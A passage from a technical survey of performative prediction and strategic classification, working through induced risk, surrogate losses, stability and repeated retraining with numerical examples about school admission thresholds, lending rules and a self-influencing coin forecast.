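where the subscripts stand for second derivatives. The induced risk is convex if this sum is never negative. Miller and colleagues make an assumption about each part:

- The loss is strongly convex in q, with curvature F_qq of at least γ.
- F is convex in s, so F_ss is at least 0. They call this mixture dominance: the distribution induced by an average of two parameters gives an expected loss no higher than a mixture of the two parameters' distributions does.
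- F_sq is between −εβ and εβ. Here ε limits how far the distribution moves per unit change in the parameter, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss in q changes with the data.

The curvature is then at least γ − 2εβ, so the induced risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β). For the coin, F_qq = 2, F_sq = −2e and F_ss = 0, so the curvature is 2 − 4e. The induced squared loss is therefore convex for e up to 1/2, but Perdomo and colleagues allow only values of e below 1/2 − m.

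No weaker limit on ε works in general. Miller and colleagues consider the loss −βqz + γq²/2 with the response z = εq, which gives an induced risk of (γ/2 − εβ)q². With γ = β = 1, increasing ε from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the induced risk from 0.1q² to −0.1q², so q = 0 goes from the best parameter to the worst.

Even a strong response can leave the induced risk convex if it has the right form. Miller and colleagues describe a forecast of an election margin, where predicting a large margin keeps some voters at home. If the margin shifts linearly with the model's parameters, and the prediction is also linear in them, then the forecast error is linear too, and its square is convex however strong the response.

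For classification, the direction of the response can matter more than its strength. In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) study a case where only people in the unfavored class change their features, and nobody's true label changes. They prove that the induced risk is convex for responses of any strength, provided that more accurate models make the population harder to classify. For example, suppose there is one feature x, the score is qx, and these people shift x by aq. Their score becomes qx + aq², which is convex in q if a is positive. A convex loss that increases with their score is then also convex in q. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proves a similar result for two common losses when only people with negative labels respond, under conditions on the cost of changing features.

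*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) replaces strong convexity with a weaker condition that has to hold only on the distribution that the induced-optimal model produces. But the theorem also assumes that this model is stable. The coin satisfies that assumption only if e = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to the coin when e is nonzero.

### Surrogate losses

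The 0-1 loss is itself not convex. A small change in a classifier's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the error rate on a set of examples is flat almost everywhere and gives a training method no direction to follow. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimise, and hope that the error rate falls with it. For a label Y of +1 or −1 and a score s whose sign is the prediction, the usual choices are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Ys), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−Ys)).

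A surrogate loss is consistent if, on any fixed distribution, bringing its expected value down to the minimum over all scoring functions also brings the error rate down to its minimum. As Frank (2025) explains in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a score of zero. Hinge, logistic and squared loss all meet this condition.

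The coin example shows that the guarantee can fail when the population responds. Minimising the induced squared loss gives q = 1/3 and an error rate of 23.3%. Minimising the logistic loss, which is the logarithmic loss for a forecast written as a score, gives an error rate of about 23.9%. Both are higher than the 20% error rate at q = 1/2.

The best-developed theory concerns adversarial responses, in which an opponent moves each case to the worst point within reach. Frank notes that no convex surrogate is consistent for every distribution in this setting. In the standard counterexample, positive and negative cases are equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the opponent can move each case by the ball's radius. The classifier's score is slightly positive everywhere except at the center, where it is slightly negative. The opponent can move every positive case to the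 center and keep every negative case away from it, so the classifier is always wrong, whereas predicting the same label everywhere would be wrong half the time. Yet the surrogate loss approaches its minimum as the classifier's scores shrink toward zero.

This counterexample is artificial because the two classes are identical. For distributions with a density, consistency fails only if the best classifier against the opponent is not unique, in a specific technical sense. Frank also bounds how fast the adversarial error falls as the surrogate loss falls, including for convex surrogates. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves bounds for linear models and small neural networks, using a surrogate that levels off for badly wrong scores and is therefore not convex.

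A more practical problem with the ordinary hinge loss is that it gives training no signal from people who move to game the classifier. Hikri and Rosenfeld point out that they all stop exactly at the decision boundary, where the score is 0 and the loss is 1. In the school example, an able applicant who rises from 0.6 to a threshold of 0.7 has a loss of 1, and so does an unable one who rises from 0.4 to a threshold of 0.5. If the threshold changes slightly, both applicants move with it and their losses stay at 1.

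*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) introduced a replacement, the strategic hinge. For a linear score w·x + b and people who can move a distance of up to r, a simple version is

max(0, 1 − Y(w·x + b + r‖w‖)).

The strategic hinge computes the score from the original features and adds r‖w‖, the most anyone can raise their score by moving. A person ends up accepted exactly when this increased score is at least zero, so the strategic hinge is never below the 0-1 loss after gaming. The loss is convex for people with negative labels, but for people with positive labels the added term enters with a minus sign and can make the loss non-convex. In the simulation by Hikri and Rosenfeld, training that ignored gaming reached 62.9% accuracy once people responded, compared with 88.4% for the strategic hinge.

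When responses change outcomes, the usual surrogate losses need a different correction. In the model by Kirev and colleagues, the 0-1 loss on the induced distribution depends on the prediction and the original label separately, while the usual surrogates depend only on whether the two agree. They build a new surrogate from logistic pieces. It is convex and never below the induced error if two coefficients, which they calculate from the response, are zero or negative.

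That condition holds in their medical example, where a pessimistic diagnosis makes the disease more likely to progress, but it can fail in the traffic example. If the label "busy" multiplies the chance of heavy traffic by a, and the label "clear" raises it from p to p + b(1 − p), the condition is a + b ≥ 1. If "busy" halves the chance and b is 0.2, the sum is 0.7 and the guarantee is lost. Kirev and colleagues found that their surrogate beat ordinary training on credit and income data, but they simulated the response with the same formula they used to build the surrogate, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work if a developer had the formula wrong.

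## Why the lowest induced risk and the lowest original risk can belong to different classifiers

Training on past data gives a developer the source-optimal classifier, h_S*, or something close to it. The developer would usually rather have the induced-optimal classifier, h_T*, because its error after deployment is the lowest. Chen and colleagues define the two almost identically:

h_S* minimises R(h; D_S) over all h in H

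h_T* minimises R(h; D(h)) over all h in H.

Source risk is measured on the same distribution, D_S, for every classifier, while induced risk is measured for each classifier on the distribution it induces. A classifier g with lower source risk than h can therefore have higher induced risk, because the induced risks depend on D(g) and D(h), which may resemble neither D_S nor each other.

Without some restriction on the distribution map, source risks don't constrain induced risks. Take any classifier h and any feature value x. If deploying h produced a population in which everyone had features x and label h(x), the induced risk of h would be 0. If everyone had features x and the opposite label, it would be 1, and a mixture of the two populations can give any value in between. An arbitrary map can set the induced risk of each classifier separately, so the classifier with the lowest source risk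 could have the highest induced risk.

Real populations don't react so arbitrarily, but the order can also reverse under ordinary gaming, covariate shift and label shift, for a different reason in each case.

### Gaming changes what a feature indicates

In the school example, the source-optimal threshold of 0.5 has a higher induced risk than 0.7 because announcing 0.5 changes what a score indicates about an applicant. Almost everyone who then scores exactly 0.5 is an unable applicant who prepared for the test.

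The school can recover by raising the threshold, because able and unable applicants can add the same 0.2 to their scores. Cyffers and colleagues note that if both classes shift in the same way, a sufficiently flexible set of classifiers can compensate for the change. In their main case, though, only people in the unfavored class move, and they move further when the classifier puts more weight on the features they can change.

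To see how this affects training, suppose half of all applicants are good and have a feature value of x = 1, while the other half are bad and have x = −1. The classifier accepts anyone whose score qx is positive. Bad applicants respond to the weight q by shifting their feature to −1 + 0.25q.

On the source data, every positive q separates the two groups perfectly. The logistic loss still falls as q grows, because larger scores count as more confident, so training on the source data pushes q up without limit. But when q is above 4, the bad applicants' feature becomes positive, the classifier accepts them all, and the error rate is 50%. The induced logistic loss is lowest when q is about 2.5, where the classifier makes no errors.

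Cyffers and colleagues prove a more general version of this. In their model, the weights that minimize induced risk stay below a limit that shrinks as the response gets stronger. The effect resembles regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, and may explain why regularized models have done fairly well in experiments on performative prediction.

Ordinary regularization doesn't reliably narrow the gap between the source-optimal and induced-optimal classifiers. Chen and colleagues added two standard penalties in a simulation based on US credit scores and found no significant reduction. A likely reason is that people in the simulation responded to the loan decision, not to the size of the classifier's weights.

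Institutions may also arrive at the stricter rule by trial and error. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions that choose between a moderate rule and a harsh one. The moderate rule can't detect gaming. The harsh rule rejects users who fake their features, but it also rejects good users who don't inflate theirs. If nobody reacted, the moderate rule would be more accurate. In a simulation that starts with an even split between strategies, all institutions end up with the harsh rule, all good users adapt to it, and all bad users fake without success. The harsh rule then makes no errors, but every good user must make an effort that the moderate rule would not have required from an honest population.

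### Covariate shift can defeat the best possible rule

Gaming changes the relationship between features and labels, so a rule based on the old relationship is likely to do badly. Covariate shift, which Chen and colleagues use to model real improvement, leaves the relationship unchanged.

Under covariate shift, the source-optimal rule can have a higher induced risk than a rule that does worse on the source distribution, even though the source-optimal rule minimises the error rate on every distribution the shift can produce. It does so because it predicts the more likely label at each feature value. Which label is more likely depends only on the probability of Y given X, and covariate shift doesn't change that probability.

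Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three score bands:

| Band | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Top | 0.2 | 0.95 |

Rule A accepts the middle and top bands, and rule B accepts only the top band. After the lender deploys either rule, half of the people in the band just below the cutoff move up one band and then repay as often as everyone else in their new band. A fifth of all applicants therefore move from the low band to the middle under rule A, and from the middle to the top under rule B.

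On the source distribution, rule A wrongly rejects 5% of the low band and wrongly accepts 40% of the middle band and 5% of the top band. Its risk is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.19. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| Population | Low, middle and top shares | Risk of A | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, D_S | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| After deploying A, D(A) | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
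| After deploying B, D(B) | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Rule A has the lower risk in every row, as it must, since it predicts the more likely label in every band. But its induced risk is 0.26, and that of rule B is only 0.16. The lender could get the 0.12 in the last row by using A on people who had reacted to B, but only until they reacted to A. (Accepting everyone would have a risk of 0.55 and rejecting everyone 0.45, if nobody moves in those cases, so B is the best of the four possible cuts.)

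The middle band causes the reversal. Even the best prediction there is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 5% in the other two bands. Rule A moves people into this band, and rule B moves people out of it.

Chen and colleagues express this with importance weights, the ratios of new to old shares, which are also used to correct for ordinary covariate shift. The induced risk is the sum of the source errors, each multiplied by its band's weight. For A, the weights of the low, middle and top bands are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so its source errors of 0.02, 0.16 and 0.01 become 0.01, 0.24 and 0.01. For B, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, so its source errors of 0.02, 0.24 and 0.01 become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.02. Since the weights average 1 over the source population, a rule's induced risk is higher than its source risk when the population grows mainly where the rule makes many errors.

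The ranking reverses only if the response is fairly large. If a fraction m of the band below the cut moves up, the induced risk is 0.19 + 0.14m for A and 0.27 − 0.22m for B. The two are equal when m is about 22%, and below that A is better on both measures. The ranking can reverse even if the improvement isn't real. If half the band moves up by gaming and the movers keep their old chances of repaying, B still has the lower induced risk, at 0.23 compared with 0.37 for A.

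This reversal depends on some people being harder to predict than others. If the middle band repaid 95% of the time, A would be wrong about 5% of people in every band. Its risk would be 0.05 however people moved, and no other rule could do better on any population. The best possible rule can lose its lead under covariate shift only if its error rate varies across feature values. If the allowed class doesn't contain that rule, the order can reverse even when features determine labels exactly, because the remaining rules' errors may be concentrated in part of the population.

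Rule B is also the stricter of the two, which fits the more general finding in *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) that real improvement favors conservative classifiers. A wrong rejection matters less because the rejected person may improve enough to be accepted, while a wrong acceptance matters more because other people may aim for the same feature value and stop there.

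In the school example, suppose again that preparing for the test teaches the coursework. Thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51 both have a source risk of 0.01. After applicants respond, the threshold of 0.51 makes no errors, because everyone who reaches it is able. At 0.49, a fifth of applicants study just enough to reach the threshold but still fall slightly short of the ability they need. Together with the applicants who were already between 0.49 and 0.5, they bring the induced risk to 0.21.

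Sharma and Sun (2025) compare improvement with gaming in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*. They study a very cautious rule that accepts only feature values that appeared with a positive label in the training data, in a setting where each feature value has one true label. If people truly improve, letting them change their features more can only lower this rule's error. The error generally rises if they are gaming instead, because more people with negative labels can then imitate those with positive ones.

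A threshold of 0.6 in the school example behaves similarly. If applicants can truly improve by up to r, its error rate falls from 0.1 to 0 as r increases to 0.1, and stays at 0 for larger r. If they can only game, the error rate is |0.1 − r|, which also falls to 0 at r = 0.1 but then rises.

Attias and colleagues tested the idea on three real datasets and a synthetic one by letting people the model had rejected improve by a limited amount. Models with a heavier penalty for false acceptances sometimes started with more errors, but their error rates fell quickly as the limit increased, in some cases to zero. Because the improvements were simulated, the experiments support the argument about which rules benefit from improvement but don't show how much real applicants would improve.

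Attias and colleagues also point out that people who change to satisfy a classifier can lose the quality it is supposed to detect. Their example is an athlete who builds strength at the expense of endurance. If a marathon team selected runners by strength, some good runners could train until the team accepted them and become bad runners in the process, and a stricter strength requirement alone would not prevent this.

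### Label shift rewards uneven errors

Deployment can also change how many people have each label. Chen and colleagues model this with replicator dynamics, a tool from evolutionary game theory. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) tests its theory on the same kind of model. It describes the basic assumption that the share of people who choose one strategy over another grows with the ratio of the two strategies' average utilities. Here the strategies are the labels themselves, such as qualified or unqualified, and people copy those who do well.

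Chen and colleagues measure how well a label does, its "fitness", by how often the classifier gets that label right. For the positive label, this is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people with positive labels whom h accepts. The average fitness of the whole population is 1 minus the source risk. If p is the share of positive labels before deployment and p(h) the share afterwards, then

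p(h) / p = TPR / (1 − source risk).

Because this is label shift, it changes neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people with negative labels whom h accepts.

Suppose half the population is positive and an institution can choose between rules V and W:

| Rule | TPR | FPR | Source risk | Positive share afterwards | Induced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.563 | 0.1875 |
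| W | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.205 | 0.597 | 0.175 |

For rule V, the new positive share is 0.5 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 0.5625. The rule misclassifies 10% of positives and 30% of negatives, so its induced risk is 0.5625 × 0.10 + 0.4375 × 0.30 = 0.1875. Rule W is slightly worse on the source data but better after the response.

Under label shift, the two risks differ by the change in the positive share times the difference between the error rates on the two labels:

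induced risk − source risk = (p(h) − p) × (Err₊ − Err₋),

where Err₊ is the error rate on positives and Err₋ the error rate on negatives. Substituting the replicator formula for p(h) gives

induced risk = source risk − p(1 − p)(Err₊ − Err₋)² / (1 − source risk).

In this model, deployment never raises a classifier's risk, because the label on which the classifier has the lower error rate becomes more common. The reduction grows with the square of the difference between the two error rates. That difference is 0.20 for V and 0.31 for W, so the risk falls by about 0.013 for V and 0.030 for W. W therefore has the lower induced risk, even though its risk on the source data is 0.005 higher than V's.

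W has a lower induced risk than V, but not because it is more lenient. A strict rule that is wrong about 36% of positives and 5% of negatives would have exactly the same two risks as W, and in the lending example the stricter rule had the lower induced risk. If the copying continued for many rounds under V or W, the positive share would approach 1, and the risks would approach 0.10 for V and 0.05 for W.

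If the allowed class contains trivial rules, they can have the lowest induced risk. A rule that accepts everyone is right about all positives and wrong about all negatives, so its source risk is 0.5. Under the model, every negative then becomes positive in one round, so the induced risk is 0. Rejecting everyone also gives an induced risk of 0, because everyone becomes negative. Neither V nor W would be induced-optimal if the institution could choose one of these rules.

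This happens because the model counts a correct rejection as a success for the person rejected. Most unqualified applicants would presumably rather be accepted by mistake. If fitness instead means the chance of acceptance, accepting everyone gives nobody a reason to change, and the induced risk of that rule is 0.5 rather than 0. The induced risks of V and W become 0.15 and about 0.135, so W still has the lower one and the reversal remains.

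### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a way to account for all these cases. Let f be the classifier in use now and h a possible replacement. Then

R(h; D(h)) = R(h; D(f)) + [R(h; D(h)) − R(h; D(f))].

The equation is true by simple arithmetic, since it adds and subtracts the same term. It separates two ways of achieving a low induced risk. A developer can lower the first term by learning, which means finding a classifier that fits the present population better. The term in brackets is the effect of steering, which means moving the population to a distribution on which h makes fewer errors. The developer can estimate the first term from labeled data on the present population alone, but estimating the second requires deploying h or having a model of how people would respond.

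Suppose the lender now uses rule A, with a risk of 0.26, and considers replacing it with B. On the present applicants, B has a risk of 0.38, so the replacement loses 0.12 on learning. Deploying B then changes the applicants, which lowers its risk to 0.16 and gains 0.22 from steering. Overall, the replacement reduces the lender's risk by 0.10. A lender who looked only at the present applicants would see the loss of 0.12 and keep A.

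The split between learning and steering depends on which classifier the lender starts with. A lender who switches from B to A gains 0.04 on learning, because A has a risk of 0.12 on the present applicants and B has 0.16. The lender then loses 0.14 on steering, as A's risk rises from 0.12 to 0.26. The total is again 0.10, this time a loss, but the two parts are not the earlier ones with their signs reversed.

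The source distribution can also serve as the starting point. Each classifier then has its own steering effect, the difference between its induced risk and its source risk. The source-optimal classifier fails to be induced-optimal exactly when some other classifier has an advantage in steering that is larger than its disadvantage in source risk. The examples compare as follows:

| Source-optimal rule and alternative | Alternative's disadvantage in source risk | Alternative's advantage in steering | Reduction in induced risk |
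|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Rules A and B | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| Rules V and W | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

Steering in this sense need not be deliberate. The lender that deploys A steers applicants into the middle band whether or not it knows that they will respond. But steering can also be a business strategy. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a video platform that could reward creators for making consistent videos, to make each new video's popularity easier to predict. The platform's error would fall even if it had learned nothing more about what viewers like.

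A firm that can't steer its users is like a price taker, the economist's term for a seller too small to affect the market price. Such a firm can do no better than fit its present data, while a firm with more power over its users may gain by changing the data.

### When the two classifiers coincide

The simplest condition is a constant distribution map, meaning that every classifier induces the same distribution. Perdomo and colleagues note that the induced-optimal classifier is then the one that ordinary supervised learning would choose. This assumes training on the induced distribution, which may differ from D_S. The source-optimal classifier is also induced-optimal only if it is best on both distributions, as it is when they are identical.

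Suppose that every applicant to the school takes a preparation course that adds 0.2 to their score and nothing to their ability, whatever threshold the school announces. The map is constant, but on the new scores the best threshold is 0.7, and the source-optimal threshold of 0.5 has a risk of 0.2. The school's old data are out of date, though its choice of classifier didn't cause the change.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner model a competitive market in which each person picks one of many firms at random, so a change by one firm affects only a small share of the population. As the number of firms grows, each firm's distribution map becomes almost constant, though the population still responds to the firms' classifiers as a group. A small lender can therefore train on data from the present market with little loss, but data from before lenders began to use such classifiers could mislead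 it. If the lenders agreed to change their rules together, the map would no longer be nearly constant.

The same classifier can have the lowest induced risk and the lowest original risk even when the map isn't constant. In the three-band example, if only 10% of the band below the cut moves up, A and B induce different distributions but A is still best on both measures. With a small set of classifiers, a weak response may not change their order, because one can be better than the others by a wide enough margin. When the developer can adjust a parameter continuously, there is usually no such margin, and in the coin example under squared loss, any response separates the two optimal values.

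The second condition is that the source-optimal classifier makes no errors on the distribution it induces. Risk can't be negative, so no other classifier can have a lower induced risk. This holds for any map and any nonnegative loss.

The condition concerns errors after deployment, so a classifier can fail it despite making no errors on the source data. The school's threshold of 0.5 has a source risk of 0 and an induced risk of 0.2. Attias and colleagues prove that this can happen even when people respond by really improving. In some cases, at least one allowed classifier makes no errors on the source data, but every allowed classifier has an error rate of at least 50% after people improve.

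In a simple case of this kind, half the applicants score 0 and half score 1. Applicants are able if they score at least 0.6, but the school can only set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. All these thresholds have a source risk of 0, because initially nobody scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the applicants who score 0 can improve as much as they like, but do only what is needed to get in. They stop at the threshold, which is below 0.6, so the school wrongly admits all of them. Every allowed threshold therefore has an induced risk of 0.5.

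The probability of Y given X never changed in this case, but people moved to scores at which the school had no data, so the importance weights of Chen and colleagues had no past cases to reweight and can't correct for the move. If people move only to feature values that already occur in the source population, a classifier with a source risk of 0 also has an induced risk of 0 under covariate shift, because the induced risk is a weighted sum of errors that are all zero.

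Even when the second condition holds, the source-optimal classifier may not be the only induced-optimal one. If preparation teaches the coursework and applicants can improve by up to 0.2, every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 has an induced risk of 0. Attias and colleagues show that, for any true threshold and any reach, a cut anywhere from the true threshold to one full reach above it makes no errors. The source-optimal threshold is at the bottom edge of this range, so a school that estimates it from a sample may end up slightly below the range, at 0.49 for instance, where the induced risk is 0.21.

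Attias and colleagues therefore choose the strictest threshold that fits the training data, which is the lowest score of any positive example. This threshold can't be below the true one. For evenly spread scores, they prove that if the sample is large enough to keep the threshold's error below ε without improvement, its error with improvement is at most ε − r, or zero if r is larger than ε. The school can then reach an induced risk of exactly 0 with a finite sample, whereas ordinary threshold learning almost always leaves some error.

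Noise makes the second condition much harder to meet, because no classifier can avoid errors when people with the same features have different labels. The argument still works if we replace zero with the lowest risk that any classifier could have on the distribution it induces. For example, when the middle band repays 95% of the time, that minimum is 0.05, and rule A achieves it. But to calculate the minimum, a lender has to know how predictable repayment would be at every score people might move to, and how many people would move there under each rule.

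## Retraining and the classifier that is best on its own distribution

An institution that has deployed h can collect data from D(h), but not from the distributions that other classifiers would have induced. With labeled data, it can check whether any other allowed classifier would make fewer errors on the present population. If none would, h is stable:

R(h; D(h)) ≤ R(g; D(h)) for every g in H.

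An induced-optimal classifier satisfies a different condition:

R(h; D(h)) ≤ R(g; D(g)) for every g in H.

Both conditions compare h's error on D(h) with the error of every classifier g. For stability, g's error is measured on D(h), the population that reacted to h, while for induced optimality it is measured on D(g), the population that would react to g. A large labeled sample from D(h) lets us estimate R(g; D(h)) for every g, so it can confirm that h is stable. It can't confirm that h is induced-optimal, because D(g) doesn't exist until someone deploys g. The exception is when h makes no errors on D(h), in which case it must be both stable and induced-optimal.

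*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* relates the two conditions to game theory. A stable classifier corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where the institution takes people's present behavior as given and chooses its best reply. An induced-optimal classifier corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the institution moves first and anticipates how people will respond.

Neither condition implies the other. In the three-band lending example, rule A is stable because, on the applicants it induces, its error rate is 0.26 and rule B's is 0.38. Rule B is induced-optimal, with an error rate of 0.16 on the applicants it induces, but it isn't stable, because rule A's error rate on those applicants is 0.12. Under any covariate shift, the rule that predicts the more likely label at every feature value remains the best, so it is stable however high its induced risk is.

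### Repeated retraining

The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the latest data and deploy the result. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized version repeated risk minimization. It starts from some classifier h₀, and in each round the institution deploys h_t, observes D(h_t), and chooses

h_{t+1} = the classifier g in H that minimises R(g; D(h_t)).

Retraining no longer changes the classifier when h_{t+1} = h_t. Then h_t has the lowest risk on D(h_t), so it is stable by definition. Conversely, a stable classifier already has the lowest risk on its own distribution, so the institution has no reason to replace it when retraining, though it could still switch to another classifier that ties with it. In practice the process may only approach a stable classifier, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that developers stop once the updates to the model are smaller than a set threshold.

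A lender that starts with rule B and retrains will switch to A, and its error rate will rise from 16% to 26% once applicants react. On the new data A still beats B, so the lender keeps A however often it retrains. To notice the mistake, it would have to compare its current error rate with the one it recorded while using B.

Retraining does better with the coin that follows its forecast. When the developer deploys q, the true chance for X = +1 is 1/2 + m + eq, so the best forecast on the resulting data uses

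q_{t+1} = m + e·q_t.

With m = e = 0.2, a developer who starts from the source-optimal value of 0.2 and retrains repeatedly gets 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. Each round reduces the distance to 0.25 by a factor of five. At 0.25 the forecast matches the true chance, and retraining changes nothing. The induced squared loss has then fallen from 0.194 to 0.1875. The lowest induced loss is 0.183, at q = 1/3, so retraining achieves about 60% of the possible improvement. A developer who deployed q = 1/3 and then retrained would move away from it, to about 0.267.

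### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the population's response is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. They measure the response by the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem has three assumptions:

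- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, meaning that W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖ for any two parameter settings θ and φ.
- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature of at least γ.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope in the parameters changes by at most β when the parameters or the data point move by a distance of 1.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

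The main step of the proof compares retraining from two starting points. Let G(θ) be the parameters that minimise the expected loss on D(θ), so that one round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ). For simplicity, suppose G(θ) is never on the boundary of the allowed set.

1. On D(φ), the expected loss has a slope of zero at G(φ), because that is its minimum.
2. Replacing D(φ) with D(θ) moves the data by an average distance of at most ε‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, the slope at G(φ) is then at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
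3. On D(θ), the minimum is at G(θ), and strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ per unit of distance from there. The slope at G(φ) is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

Together, the last two steps give

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two starting points closer together, and repeated retraining makes them all converge to the same point. For the coin, γ and β are both 2 and ε equals e, so εβ/γ is 0.2, exactly the rate at which q approached 0.25. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that these assumptions alone cannot guarantee a faster rate.

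The assumptions are also hard to relax. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome is always 1 more than the forecast, so that εβ/γ = 1. Each round of retraining then raises the forecast by 1, and no forecast is stable. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the response is. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. Retraining moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1. It therefore alternates between −1 and 1, although θ = 0 is stable.

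The theorem also assumes that the developer observes each induced distribution exactly. When the developer retrains on samples instead, Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β), and the sample size in their guarantee grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### How far a stable point can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance d between any stable point and any induced-optimal one. Let L limit how much the loss changes when a data point moves by a distance of 1. On the stable point's own distribution, the induced-optimal point has a higher loss than the stable point, by at least γd²/2. But once each model faces its own distribution, the induced-optimal point has a loss at least as low. The change of distribution must make up the difference, and it can change the loss by at most Lεd. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and

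d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For the coin with q between 0 and 1/2, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance between 1/4 and 1/3 is 0.083.

To test retraining on more realistic data, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 people's records from a public credit dataset. Of these people, 45% had defaulted. The lender predicts default by logistic regression on ten features, with a penalty on large weights that makes the loss strongly convex. People can change three of the features: their use of credit lines and their numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans. Each person shifts these features by −ε times the lender's weights. This lowers their predicted risk but leaves their actual chance of default unchanged.

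Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a two-feature version, simple enough to map the whole loss surface, retraining settled close to the induced optimum with a small ε and oscillated with a large one. The penalty gives γ ≈ 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was that small. A variant that takes a single gradient step before each deployment also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the theoretical condition for that variant. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary in this simulation.

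The simulated response is unusually regular, though, because everyone shifts by the same amount, including people the lender would accept anyway. As a result, nobody bunches up at the cutoff as the school's applicants do.

Miller and colleagues showed that a stable point can also have the highest induced risk. In their convexity example with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.6, the loss is −qz + q²/2 and the population responds with z = 0.6q. The induced risk is then highest at q = 0, but retraining converges to that point because each round multiplies q by 0.6.

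Each retraining step looks like an improvement on the data available at the time. Suppose the developer has deployed q = 1, so z = 0.6 and the loss is −0.1. On these data, q = 0.6 has a loss of −0.18, so the developer switches to it. The population then moves to z = 0.36, and the loss becomes −0.036, which is higher than the −0.1 before the switch.

All the assumptions of the convergence theorem hold here, since ε = 0.6 is below γ/β = 1. If q can range from −r to r, then L = r and the distance bound is 1.2r. The bound holds but is useless, because the best points are only r away from the stable one. The excess loss at the stable point is 0.1r², which grows without limit as the range widens. In this example, retraining converges to the worst point whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Below γ/(2β), the same stable point is the best one. A developer therefore can't tell from convergence alone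 whether a stable model is good.

### When no classifier is stable

The convergence theorem doesn't cover the 0-1 loss, which is neither convex nor smooth. The school example, where applicants can game up to 0.2 points, has many stable thresholds. Suppose the school announces a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7. Everyone who started between t − 0.2 and t now scores exactly t. Unable applicants in this cluster make up a share 0.7 − t of all applicants, and able ones make up a share t − 0.5. A slightly higher threshold would reject the whole cluster, which helps only if most of it is unable, meaning t is below 0.6. A slightly lower threshold makes no difference, because nobody scores between t − 0.2 and t.

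Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is therefore stable, if we allow ties, and the induced error falls from 0.1 to 0 as the threshold rises across that range. If the school starts at 0.50 and adjusts its threshold in steps of 0.01, retraining raises it by one step per round until it reaches 0.60. The school then misclassifies 10% of applicants and cannot tell from its data that a threshold of 0.70 would eliminate the errors.

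Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) found in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that these stable thresholds exist only because everyone responds. They consider populations in which a higher score makes a positive label more likely, and in which some people respond with perfect rationality while others never change their features. No threshold is stable in such a mixed population, however small the second group is.

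The gap below the threshold explains why. Suppose a fifth of the school's applicants never prepare for the test. When the threshold is 0.60, everyone who prepares has left the range from 0.40 to 0.60, so the only people scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 are able applicants who didn't prepare. On the present data, the school can lower the threshold to 0.50 and admit them without admitting any unable applicants. But when it announces 0.50, the unable applicants who prepare gather there instead, and the school has to raise the threshold again.

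With steps of 0.01, retraining now cycles. It raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.59, where the data from 1,000 applicants show 106 errors at the current threshold, 100 at 0.60, and 88 at 0.50. The school therefore returns to 0.50, where it makes 160 errors, and the threshold begins to rise again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that retraining oscillates in this way between the source-optimal threshold and a higher one.

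There is still an induced-optimal threshold, 0.70, with an error rate of 4%, but retraining never reaches it. A school that started at 0.70 would move away from it after one round, because a threshold of 0.50 makes no errors on the applicants who have reacted to 0.70.

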